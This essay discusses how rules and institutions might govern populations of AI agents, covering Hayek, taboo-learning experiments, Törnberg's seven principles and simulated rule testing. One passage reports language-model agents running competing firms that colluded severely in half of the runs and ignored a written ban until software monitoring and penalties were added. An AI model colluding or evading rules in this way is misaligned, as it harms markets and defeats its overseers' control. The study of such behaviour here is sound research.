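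A taboo on eating a poisonous berry helped the agents learn to avoid it, because punishment came much sooner than illness. They learned even faster when a second taboo also banned a harmless berry. The agents then had more violations to punish, so they became good at enforcing taboos sooner, which made the useful taboo more effective.

This makes it harder to clear away useless rules. A reformer who tested the ban on the harmless berry by itself would find no benefit, but removing it would slow the agents' learning about the poison. It is a small example of Hayek's claim that a rule is hard to judge apart from the rules around it. However, the researchers chose the taboos and supplied the rewards for punishing, so the agents learned to follow and enforce rules but did not invent them.

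In later work, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) did not set the rule in advance. Their agents observed which acts were publicly punished, learned to predict what the group would disapprove of, and were built to be inclined to punish the same things. Groups of these agents settled on useful norms more reliably than groups without that inclination. One such norm was about which colour of berry to plant, since everyone did better if most agents planted the same colour. These agents had no language, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal about rules and punishment from human writing, so it may need silly rules much less as a way to learn.

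### Seven principles and a way to test them

Törnberg draws on research about human institutions to propose seven principles for populations of agents. He illustrates them with a scientific journal whose authors, reviewers and editors are all AI agents.

1. Those who benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it. An operator would earn credits when its agents review papers, and spend credits to submit new ones.
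2. Agents with authority should record their reasons, and others should be able to appeal. An editor would keep its position only by making good decisions.
3. Tasks that call for different standards should be separate. Reviewers would check whether a finding is sound, and a different process would decide how much attention it deserves.
4. Judgments should come from varied and independent sources.
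5. The institution should reward those who find errors, and a correction should reach any later work that relied on the mistake.
6. People should set the goals and decide which risks are acceptable, while agents choose their methods.
7. The institution should test its rules and revise them.

Törnberg warns that each principle could backfire. Suppose agents submit 10,000 papers a day, each paper needs three reviews, and each submission obliges its operator to supply three. The journal will receive the 30,000 reviews it needs, but operators can meet the requirement with careless ones. Törnberg suggests having agents review the reviews, which helps only if that second check is harder to fake than the reviews themselves. He presents MoltJournal, a journal he built along these lines, as an illustration of the principles and not as evidence that they work.

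Törnberg treats the principles as hypotheses and proposes to test them by placing matched populations of agents under different rules. Researchers who compare two countries can rarely tell whether an outcome came from a law or from the people, their history or their wealth. With agents, they can give the same models the same tasks and resources and change only the rule. He wants such tests to measure what a population achieves separately from whether it stays within the limits people have set, because a rule could improve one and harm the other.

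*Institutional AI* reports an experiment close to this design, in which language models ran competing firms. With no rule against collusion, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. A written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. In a third version, a public document set out penalties for collusion, and software looked for signs of it and applied the penalties. Severe collusion then fell to about 6 per cent of runs. This supports Tennenholtz's point about obedience. The designers could write an effective rule in advance, but only by changing the agents' incentives.

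### Whether Hayek's argument carries over

In arguing for inherited rules, Hayek assumes that people live for decades, remember how others behaved, and learn from predecessors they cannot copy exactly. AI agents differ in all three ways, which weakens parts of his argument and strengthens others.

Reputation works less well. Suppose an agent checks software for customers. Honest work earns its operator 2 pounds a week. Careless work earns 10 pounds, but the customers find out and nobody hires that agent again. If a pound next week is worth 90 pence today, honest work is worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 pounds, which is more than careless work earns. But if the operator can bring back the same agent under a new name, she can earn 10 pounds from careless work every week.

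A designed rule can fix this. If operators have to leave a deposit of more than 8 pounds and lose it each time an agent does careless work, honesty is again the more profitable choice. Törnberg similarly wants accountability to rest with identifiable people or organisations, who are harder to replace than agents. Informal norms among the agents are unlikely to be enough where new identities are free.

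Copying also changes how practices pass from one agent to the next. Unlike a human apprentice, a new copy starts with everything the original had learned, including skills no one could put into words. But resetting an agent can wipe out a practice it took months to acquire. And a thousand identical copies may all try the same thing, so they provide little variety for selection to act on. Unless designers vary the agents or their rules, a large population may learn no more than a small one.

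The greatest difference is how easily rules can be tested. Suppose that populations fail at a task 50 per cent of the time under one rule and 40 per cent under another. With 20 trials of each, the worse rule would do at least as well as the better one about three times in ten. With 2,000 trials of each, this would almost never happen. Villages that try one sowing date a year would need many generations to collect that much evidence. Researchers can run agents in parallel and may collect it within days, without waiting for a bad rule to ruin anyone.

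Such trials can still mislead. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, note that a rule for taking turns may work with a few agents but break down with many, as some learn to flood the channel before others can speak. They also warn that rules can be so strict that nothing new emerges for researchers to study. A result may hold only for the model that produced it, so designers would have to repeat the trials with each new model. Testing is also harder when the agents belong to different companies, since A2A lets companies keep their agents' workings private. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge therefore applies more strongly to agents from many firms than to a fleet with one owner.

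Simulated trials are most informative about how agents respond to a rule and to one another, because the simulation can use the same agents that will later do the work. They are less informative about the outside world, which researchers have to build into the simulation themselves. If nobody programmed late frosts into a simulated valley, the trials would favour sowing in March, however many times the researchers ran them.
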